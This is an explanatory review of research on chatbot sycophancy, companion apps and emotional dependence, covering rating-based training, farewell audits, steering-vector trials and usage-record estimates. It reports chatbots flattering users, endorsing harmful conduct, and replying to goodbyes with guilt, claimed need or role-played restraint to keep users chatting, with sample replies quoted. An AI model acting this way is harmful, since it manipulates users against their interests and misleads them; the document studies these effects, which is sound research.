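The episode provides better evidence than a simulation does that rewarding approval can make a commercial chatbot more sycophantic. However, the account of what went wrong is OpenAI's own early assessment of its mistake. OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It also did not publish figures on whether people used ChatGPT more during those few days or felt worse afterwards.

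### Training on real people's ratings

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger experiment, isolated the effect of training on human ratings. It used ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbot replies in 2023. The researchers trained one version of a small Llama model on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also adapted to each person's ratings. Two years after giving their ratings, 530 of the participants returned to compare these two versions with the original Llama model and with a model that was only given a description of the user. They talked to all four side by side without knowing which was which.

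Participants preferred the two versions trained on ratings. These versions were also more sycophantic, more verbose and more relationship-seeking, meaning they did more to present themselves as a person and build a bond with the user. Tests of 100 models have found that relationship-seeking is increasing. Adapting to the individual added little to the gain from pooled ratings, so most of the shift in this experiment came from training on what people in general like, without any knowledge of who was vulnerable. The conversations typically lasted about five exchanges, so the ratings capture first impressions.

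Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the real users did, but they predicted individual people's choices poorly, raised different topics and were much more alike than real people are. The results support Williams and colleagues' finding that users' ratings push a chatbot towards flattery, since real people's ratings had the same effect as simulated ones. Williams and colleagues' finding that a chatbot picks out the vulnerable 2% is less secure, because it depends on how individuals differ, which simulated users imitate badly. Kirk and colleagues did not set out to recruit the vulnerable people needed to test it.

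### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Few companies publish their training methods, but researchers can talk to a finished product and record its replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) used this approach to study how chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. It found farewells in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and in 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot, with rates above half in the longest conversations.

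They then audited six companion apps. GPT-4o wrote the user's side of each conversation, and after four exchanges the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies per app, and two of them independently judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. The shares were:

- PolyBuzz: 59%
- Talkie: 57%
- Replika: 31%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%
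- Flourish: 0%

The paper's average of 37.4% leaves out Flourish. Across all 1,200 replies, the share was 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms "actively exploit" farewells, but an audit cannot establish what a chatbot's makers intended because it records only what the chatbot wrote. A company might have told its chatbot to hold on to users, or training for engagement might have produced the behaviour unintentionally. The model might also be imitating possessive lovers in popular fiction. Character.ai offers millions of characters created by its users, some of whom may have wanted a possessive one. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause to future research. Guessing is risky, since Chai, the company that published its engagement training, had the lowest share of manipulative replies among the five apps that produced any. Flourish does show that a companion app can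 let users leave without manipulating them, although it is run for a public benefit as well as for profit.

An app's buttons and menus are better evidence of a company's choices than its chatbot's replies, because designers build the buttons and menus while a language model generates the replies. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) examined the interfaces of five widely used companion apps and found substantial dark patterns (designs that steer people against their interests or wishes) and widespread game-like features. Both audits cover a small part of the market, which grew from 16 active companion apps in 2022 to 337 by July 2025.

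### Why people stayed, and whether they resented it

The manipulative replies in the farewell audit used six tactics. To test whether such tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a reply using one of five tactics. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

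| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the reply | Seconds spent after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral reply) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 16 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 |
| Claiming to need the user | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 |
| Pressing for an answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 |
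| Hinting at something the user would miss | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 |
| Physical restraint | Jessie grabs the user's arm | 13% | 1.59 | 63 |
| Ignoring the farewell | The chatbot carries on regardless | 3% | – | – |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did, and the most effective one kept them 82 seconds longer. The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is a rise from about a quarter of a message to between three and four messages.

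Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty the reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy carrying on. The hint of "one more thing" kept people chatting by making them curious. Anger also led people to write more, often to object, but not to stay longer. Guilt and expected enjoyment did not explain the extra use. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back. In three-quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. One participant, whom Jessie had begged to stay, wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but 43% of the participants were polite to the chatbot.

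A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the hint with a neutral reply after five or fifteen minutes of conversation. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change expected enjoyment. The length of the conversation made no difference. This looks like a small case of wanting without liking. However, curiosity about an unfinished remark fades once the chatbot finishes it, while the changes that Robinson and Berridge describe in drug users can last for years.

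People resented blatant tactics more than subtle ones. In a further experiment, 1,137 people read a single farewell exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The average was 46 out of 100 after a neutral reply, 74 after physical restraint and 70 after the claim to need the user. After the hint of something more to say, it was 43, which was not statistically different from the neutral reply, even though readers recognised the hint as more manipulative. A company that tracked cancellations might therefore drop the blatant tactics and keep the hint. However, these readers were only imagining the app, and might react differently to a companion they had used for a year.

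The experiments showed that these tactics can prolong a goodbye, but not that they cause dependence. Participants had first used the chatbot, Jessie, that day and were being paid to talk to it, and most of those who wrote back were still trying to leave. The researchers did not measure whether anyone missed Jessie the next day or found it harder to stop after repeated conversations. The tactics could matter more for people who are already dependent and have resolved to log off at a set time, but the experiments included no such group.

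### Flattery in personal advice

Sycophancy could affect use more than a chatbot's attempts to keep a user from leaving, because it can occur in every reply. The fullest study of it is Stanford's *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, on three sets of prompts. It measured how often the models explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

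The study is widely known for finding that chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. That figure appears to be the average of two gaps, in percentage points, from two sets of prompts, and some accounts wrongly apply it to harmful or deceptive conduct. The first set contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. People endorsed the action in 39% of cases and the models in about 87% on average, a gap of 48 points. (The Decoder, a technology news site, also reads the study's chart in percentage points, with individual models between 38 and 55 points above the human rate.) The second set contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had condemned, so the human rate was 0% by design, and the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The 49% cannot be a relative increase,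 because no percentage increase can be calculated from zero.

The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful conduct, such as lying about having sent documents or forging a former supervisor's signature. The models endorsed 47% of these, with no human rate for comparison. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports the figures separately, but the article's own summary does not. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of a bill that would bar "excessively sycophantic" replies to children, repeats the 49% as a finding about deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour.

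Even the 47% figure needs careful interpretation, because it excludes replies that neither endorsed nor criticised the act. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 replies took a side. Endorsing 47% of those would mean endorsing about a tenth of all the harmful statements. Cheng and colleagues reasonably respond that people often take a neutral reply as approval. For example, someone who mentions a plan to forge a signature and gets handwriting tips might think the chatbot approves.

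Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how flattery affects people. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight exchanges with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. Telling them that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not weaken its influence on their judgement. Whether the tone was warm or machine-like made no difference either. According to Stanford University,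 participants rated the flattering and critical chatbots as equally objective, which suggests that many did not notice the flattery.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from people's dislike of criticism rather than any special appeal of flattery. The word "dependence" in the title is also stronger than the evidence supports. Participants reported whether they would use the chatbot again, but people also want to reuse tools that are merely useful. None of the measures covered distress at losing the chatbot or difficulty doing without it. The study does show a commercial incentive for flattery, because a developer choosing between these two chatbots by trust, quality ratings or intention to return would pick the flattering one on any of the three.

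People in distress may get more of this flattery than others. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026), which also used posts from the Reddit forum, found that models became more sycophantic when the prompt included emotional context. The paper warns that such models adjust to a user's feelings to sustain engagement. Its tests of replies can show that models adjust, but not that they do so for this purpose, since a model trained on kind replies might also go easier on someone who is upset. In either case, a lonely user who hears mostly agreement could suffer the same harm.

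Stanford University reports that Cheng's team has found ways to modify models to reduce sycophancy, and that simply having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. A developer could easily make such a change, but these experiments suggest that users would like the result less.

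## Month-long randomised trials with users

The experiments on farewells and flattery each ended within a single sitting, too soon for anyone to become dependent. Since 2025, several research groups have randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot for weeks or to give one up. People who seek out a companion chatbot are often lonelier than people who don't, so simply comparing users with non-users mixes up the chatbot's effects with the reasons people chose it. Random assignment spreads lonely people about evenly across the groups.

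Kirk and colleagues ran the largest of the month-long chatbot trials to test whether a chatbot that behaves like a friend leads people to want it more while liking it less. They work mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

### A dial for friendliness

Kirk and colleagues needed to change how friendly a chatbot was while changing as little else as possible, and used a technique called a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms them, before it picks the next word. Adding a fixed list of numbers at one layer can push the model's replies towards a particular trait:

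new numbers = old numbers + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ sets its strength. To find v, the researchers generated about 16,000 pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. They adjusted v until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the avoidant ones more likely. They left the model itself, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, unchanged. At λ = 1 it joked, claimed to have emotions and personal experiences, and confided in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as Meta had trained it to.

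A written instruction can produce a similar change, but a user can undo it by asking the chatbot to talk differently. In simulated attempts to do this, instructed models shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

However, turning up the dial also raised the model's sycophancy score on a standard test, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People who got a friendlier chatbot therefore probably got a more flattering one too, and the trial cannot separate the effects of the two.

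The 2,028 participants were British adults whose mix of age, gender and ethnicity matched the census. Each was randomly assigned one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional matters or British policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

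Before the trial began, 33% of the 2,028 participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Of all participants, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had used AI this way, 68% had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. These figures may overstate use in Britain as a whole, because people who join a paid online research panel probably use AI more than other people do.

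The researchers also checked how the five versions compared with commercial chatbots. They gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28, so results from the middle of the λ range are the most relevant to the chatbots people use.

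### Fading appeal, growing attachment

Averaged over the month, participants rated the two relationship-seeking versions above the two relationship-avoiding ones on almost everything except usefulness:

| What participants rated, from 0 to 100 | Lead of the relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 7.4 |
| How likeable it was | 5.4 |
| How helpful it was | 0.2 (not significant) |
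| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 |
| Relying on it | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Seeing it as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 |

People rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones after the first conversation, and 4 points more engaging after the twentieth. Just under half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the friendly versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session. The rest came from people warming to the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session. Ratings of short conversations capture first impressions, so a developer who relied on them would have overestimated the lasting appeal of friendliness nearly threefold. The friendly versions were still ahead after four weeks, unlike the habit-forming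 style in the invented example of styles A and B, which had become the less enjoyable one by then.

Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". This measure of sadness, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week in every group, and faster with the friendlier versions. Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, also faster with the friendlier versions. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a desire for company that the chatbot does not satisfy. They point out that friendships also lose their early excitement, but that the sense of being understood usually grows in a friendship that is going well.

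Engagingness, attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship all peaked at a friendliness setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, perhaps because the chatbot seemed to be overdoing it. With drugs and gambling, by contrast, larger doses tend to go with worse dependence. The drop at high friendliness offers little reassurance, because the peak is just above the setting that matched the median commercial model of 2025.

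Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either leave at once or stay to say goodbye to the chatbot. Pay was fixed, so staying took time but earned nothing extra. Of those who had spent a month with the chatbot, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it once. Goodbyes were most common with the moderately friendly version but also frequent with the coldest one, so friendly and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. Good manners must explain some of the goodbyes, but probably not all, because participants who said goodbye reported much more sadness than those who left (66 against 36 out of 100).

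None of this measurably improved or worsened people's emotional or social health. The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social ties into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Relationship-seeking changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations and social health by 0.04, and neither effect was statistically significant. (A standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another, and psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.) The trial was large enough that effects much beyond 0.1 standard deviations would probably have shown up. People did feel better immediately after talking to a friendly version, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

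The subject of conversation mattered more than the researchers expected. People who spent the month discussing their personal problems ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who argued about policy. Compared with people who had a single conversation, the policy group had improved and the personal group had not changed. The gap between the two groups therefore looks more like a missed benefit than harm, but people were not randomly assigned to the single-conversation study, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

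### Is this dependence?

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the chatbot and their sadness rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45% and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the chatbot more without growing sadder, and 23% grew sadder while liking it less, which the researchers call the dependency profile. For every 23 people who got a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more person fitted the dependency profile. When friendly versions were combined with personal conversations, which is closest to how people use companions, there was one more for every 11 people.

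The 23% includes everyone whose scores moved in the directions that define the profile, however small the changes. Someone whose sadness rose from 20 to 22 while their enjoyment fell slightly would count, so the figure is not the share of people who became dependent. One in 23 is a difference of about four percentage points, so most of the people who fitted the profile with a friendly chatbot would also have fitted it with a cold one.

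The sadness at an ending that the researchers measured is also closer to missing something than to wanting, which Robinson and Berridge describe as a pull towards something. The sadness rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so the rise may reflect attachment more than dependence.

Nobody in the trial had the opportunity to lose control, because each conversation lasted at most ten minutes and participants were paid to attend. Kirk and colleagues describe their results as early signals, and think displacement may be a better description than severe dependence. They did establish that a moderate dose of simulated friendship makes ordinary people more attached to a chatbot and more inclined to seek AI companionship later, without improving their wellbeing. After only one conversation, the effect on intentions to seek AI companionship was too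 small to detect.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Nine months before Kirk and colleagues published, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI released *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a report on a 28-day trial of ChatGPT with 981 people. The researchers assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups of about 109 people. Participants talked to the chatbot daily and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

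The first version, from March 2025, reported several differences between the groups. Voice seemed at first to protect people against loneliness and dependence better than text, but the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones and, among light users, with less dependence. The abstract of the current version reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions. Both versions report that people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in.

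The two versions differ less than they seem to, because much of the March account depended on comparing light users with heavy ones. Researchers randomly assigned participants to voice or text, but participants chose how many minutes to spend. Splitting a group by minutes therefore loses the benefit of random assignment, because it compares different kinds of people.

The remaining finding is a correlation for the same reason, since the trial did not randomly assign how long participants talked to ChatGPT. A participant whose partner moved out in the second week might be lonelier by the fourth, see fewer people and have talked to ChatGPT for an hour on most evenings. Her record would look the same as that of someone the chatbot had made lonely. Adjusting for her loneliness on the first day would not help, because her trouble began later. Heavy use may well have harmed some participants, but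 the trial cannot show that it did.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that turning to AI for support makes people more likely to do so again, and cites the MIT and OpenAI trial as the most direct evidence. But that trial offers little support for the claim, because assigning people to personal conversations had no significant effect. A trial by Kirk and colleagues provides better evidence. People assigned to emotional conversations relied on the chatbot more than those assigned to policy conversations, by 7 points in the first week and 10 in the fourth, and afterwards rated themselves 7.5 points more likely to seek AI companionship.

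### Do chatbots make people less lonely?

Neither trial included a group that did something unrelated to AI, so they can't show whether using a chatbot makes people more or less lonely than not using one. Other researchers have made that comparison, and their results appear to conflict.

The most favourable results come from De Freitas, who was also lead author on the farewell audit. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), by De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, reports that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person, and better than other activities such as watching videos. In a further study lasting a week, people again felt less lonely after using the companion.

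Over longer periods the benefit mostly disappears. Ruo-Ning Li and Elizabeth Dunn of the University of British Columbia (UBC) and their colleagues assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a first-year student they did not know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot the researchers had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote a one-sentence diary entry. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who had texted another student were less lonely on day 15. Sam did no better than the diary. Yet students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary, and Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. Li suspects that the students who chatted with Sam missed the chance to give support as well as receive it.

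*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) had 183 people either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Replika made no overall difference to loneliness, social health or relationships. Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater impact on their interactions with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano call this a possible cause for concern, but their main measure of impact was how far an answer was from neutral in either direction, so a helpful influence scored as highly as a harmful one.

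These results are more consistent than the papers' titles suggest. De Freitas and colleagues found that people reported relief when asked around the time of a conversation. Li and Dunn's team found that mood improved after conversations but loneliness had not changed after two weeks, and Kirk and colleagues found a brief lift in mood but no lasting benefit. Talking to a chatbot apparently helps lonely people feel better for a short time but does not make them less lonely by the end of a month.

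Dunn notes that university students have many opportunities to meet people, and suggests that AI companions could still be valuable to more isolated groups, such as elderly adults. PsyPost reports that another study of Replika did find that talking to it can alleviate loneliness.

In two of the trials, researchers also checked whether people continued once they were no longer paid, which tests habit more directly than a questionnaire. At UBC, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, followed by Sam's users and then the diarists. Guingrich and Graziano had predicted that Replika would be no more habit-forming than word games. Four weeks after the trial, it had proved less habit-forming, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). Popular word games may be quite habit-forming themselves, so this comparison doesn't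 rule out some risk. Still, the average participant did not get hooked after three weeks with a leading companion app.

A different result that often appears alongside these trials comes from a survey, Folk and Dunn's *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). It followed about 2,000 people for a year and found that more social use of chatbots predicted more emotional isolation later, and that more isolation predicted more social use later. On a broader measure of social connection, only the second link held: people who felt disconnected went on to use chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and advised against calling them a "spiral", because something else in people's lives could be driving both.

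### Three weeks of flattery

Cheng and colleagues compared flattery only with criticism. Several of the same researchers have since run a longer trial that included a neutral chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it twelve times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where approval could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

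People usually prefer to take such questions to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although they spent just as much time with other people. The researchers attributed the drop in satisfaction to how close the chatbot came to matching friends and family in making people feel understood. In a separate experiment, people who had just discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot expected that making a friend or relative understand them would take more effort.

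This is the comparison that the earlier study lacked, and flattery still had an effect. The effects were small, however, and the researchers had registered the one on social satisfaction as exploratory. The flattering chatbot was worse than the neutral one, but the trial does not show whether it was worse than having no chatbot. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then held steady, which does not look like a habit building up. Participants did feel more understood from session to session, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite, with participants feeling less understood as the weeks went by. The trials used different models, topics and questions, any of which might explain the difference.

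In a final experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. That preference could lead a company to keep the flattery anyway. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers can learn little about people who have used a chatbot daily for two years by giving one to people who had not asked for it. They can study these long-term users by taking the chatbot away instead.

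In the summer of 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran the trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Half gave up AI assistants for 14 days and half for one day, and the researchers paid them $40 a week, prorated to the length of the break. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked each person's ChatGPT account for new messages, including those sent from a phone. More than four-fifths of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection.

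Participants who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by 0.10 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person, felt better supported, and spent no less time working. Some said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas when they would previously have asked ChatGPT. The chatbot seems to have replaced the small requests that bring people into contact, which could happen without anyone looking for company. This differs from the displacement theory, in which a lonely person replaces friends with an AI companion. The benefit was greater for people who had held an account longer, but did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it.

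An effect of this size needs some caution, because the trial was designed to detect one three times as large and participants knew which group they were in. More of the one-day group dropped out (26% against 14%), perhaps because they could earn only $5.71 for abstaining, while the others could earn $80. Reweighting the results to account for the difference in dropout gave similar estimates. When participants described how their own social lives had changed, about 42% reported an improvement and about 42% reported little or no difference.

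People who are dependent on something feel worse when they lose it, at least for a while, but the group that gave up ChatGPT for two weeks was in no worse an emotional state than the group that gave it up for one day. Of those who finished the trial, 81% had abstained completely. It seems that a typical daily user of ChatGPT can go without it for two weeks if paid $80. But the trial did not include people who would not stop for $40 a week, and they are the most likely to be dependent.

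Zhao and colleagues borrowed the design from the economist Hunt Allcott, whose earlier social media trials provide more evidence about habit. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American elections. Those who deactivated spent more time with family and friends and watching television alone. They were somewhat happier and knew less about the news. Afterwards, they used Facebook much less than people who had never left. A later trial, around the 2020 election, also found that deactivation improved mood, by around 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

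If people value a product and already use the right amount of it, a month away should not change how much they use afterwards. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, separated two reasons why it might: habit and problems of self-control. The researchers paid some participants to cut their social media use for a limited period, and use stayed lower after the payments stopped, as one would expect of a habit. To test for self-control problems, as Gruber and Köszegi's argument requires, they offered others a tool for limiting their own future screen time, with no reward for using it. People set limits, and their use fell substantially. Fitting an economic model to these results, the researchers attributed 31% of social media use to problems of self-control.

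The equivalent evidence for chatbots is weaker. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial, the people who had given up AI for longer reported using it less than the others did. But among the 326 who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes. The groups also did not differ significantly on a measure of problematic use. Abstaining may have changed how people thought about their use more than it changed the use itself, or too few people may have shared their records to show a difference. Offering chatbot users a limit they could set themselves, and counting how many took it up, would be more informative.

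### How much a month can reveal

Random assignment makes these trials trustworthy on cause and effect, but it also means they provide little evidence about addiction. Someone whom a researcher pays to talk to a chatbot for ten minutes on set days cannot show impaired control, such as staying up until three in the morning or breaking a promise to stop. Participants also did not choose the chatbot, and a person who has spent weeks shaping a companion on their own phone may well be more attached to it than a volunteer is to an unfamiliar version of Llama. Kirk and colleagues did test memory, one ingredient of such a bond, and found that it made little difference over the month.

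A four-week trial cannot reproduce the year of problems that doctors normally want to see before they diagnose gaming disorder. Some of the effects may also be temporary, since interest in a new chatbot fades, and so might the sociable mood of people who have just given one up.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group of users. Suppose that 2% of users are as vulnerable as the minority in Williams and colleagues' simulation, and that a friendly chatbot raises their distress by 40 points out of 100. Each of the five versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial had about 400 users, of whom eight would be in this group. Their distress would raise the average by only 0.8 points, which is less than the margin of error on comparable ratings, around two points either way. A trial of that size could therefore miss serious harm to one user in fifty. Recruiting only vulnerable people would solve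 the statistical problem, but ethics committees are unlikely to let researchers give them a chatbot to see whether they become addicted. Evidence about them has to come mostly from people who chose to use a chatbot themselves, and from the records that they and the companies keep.

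## Usage records, follow-up studies and surveys

A company's records cover everyone who chose to use its chatbot, not just people researchers selected for a trial, so they include the few badly affected users whom a trial would probably miss. In autumn 2024, OpenAI searched its records for signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which it had never studied before. One of the researchers described the work as "going into the darkness trying to see what you find", according to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*.

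### Emotional use in ChatGPT's records

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, report the results. To protect users' privacy, nobody read the conversations. A language model answered yes-or-no questions about each one instead, beginning with whether it showed loneliness, vulnerability, self-doubt, problematic use or possible dependence. If any answer was yes, the model went on to narrower questions, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user by a pet name. OpenAI ran about 36 million such checks on more than 3 million conversations. (The joint summary, OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, refers to nearly 40 million interactions, which appears to be the number of checks.)

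The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to lead to more emotional use than typing. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 conversations, most emotional cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice as in text. Each day the researchers selected the 1,000 people who had sent the most messages in this mode and tracked them for the rest of the study. About 6,000 of these heavy users held most of their conversations in English, the only language the checks covered.

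Most of the 6,000 showed almost no emotional cues. For most kinds of cue, the majority of heavy users triggered the check never or rarely, such as in less than 1% of conversations. Cues appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Heavy use therefore doesn't reliably indicate emotional use, much as long hours of play don't reliably indicate gaming disorder.

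Phang and colleagues also checked whether emotional use grew over time, as it should if users were forming a habit or replacing friends with the chatbot. Among heavy users with at least 14 days of activity, it mostly stayed level or declined over the three-month study. It rose in a small group, but the records do not show whether ChatGPT's behaviour or something in those people's lives caused the increase.

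A pop-up survey received 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and 2,333 from a random sample of people who used the voice mode. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and slightly more upset by changes to its voice or personality. Only a minority of either group considered it a friend. About 400 people both answered the survey and had enough English conversations to analyse. Those who called ChatGPT a friend also triggered more of the checks, which suggests that the checks detect something users recognise. The survey appeared only on ChatGPT's website, so it missed anyone who used ChatGPT only on a phone, and the voice mode was at first available only on phones.

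The usage records show that emotional use of ChatGPT is highly concentrated among a small share of users. This evidence does not show what share of users are dependent, because the heaviest users of a voice mode are not typical and a person can be affectionate towards a chatbot without needing it.

### From a percentage to a number of people

OpenAI published an estimate for all its users a year later, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In a given week, about 0.15% of active users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The company was looking for signs such as an exclusive attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to emotional dependence as defined here. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the share into people. ChatGPT had more than 800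 million weekly users at the time, so:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

ChatGPT has grown since. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that the app has one billion monthly users. OpenAI's 0.15% does not apply to that total, because it is a share of the people active in a given week. People who open ChatGPT once a month are presumably less attached to it than those who use it every week.

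The figure of 1.2 million is also less reliable because OpenAI was searching for something rare. The company acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. In a hypothetical case, 400,000 of the 800 million users are truly attached in this sense, and the detector finds 90% of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag 360,000 attached users and about 800,000 others. The total of 1.16 million is close to the published figure, but fewer than a third of the people flagged would be attached.

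The estimate could also be too low. A detector that reads messages will miss a user who cannot sleep when the service is down but never mentions it to ChatGPT. The 0.15% figure covers only one week, and if the system flags partly different people each week, it will flag more people over a year.

OpenAI found signs of attachment in 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. Most of these users' messages are probably about something else. If they send as many messages as other users do, about one in five of their messages shows attachment, and if they send five times as many, about one in 25 does.

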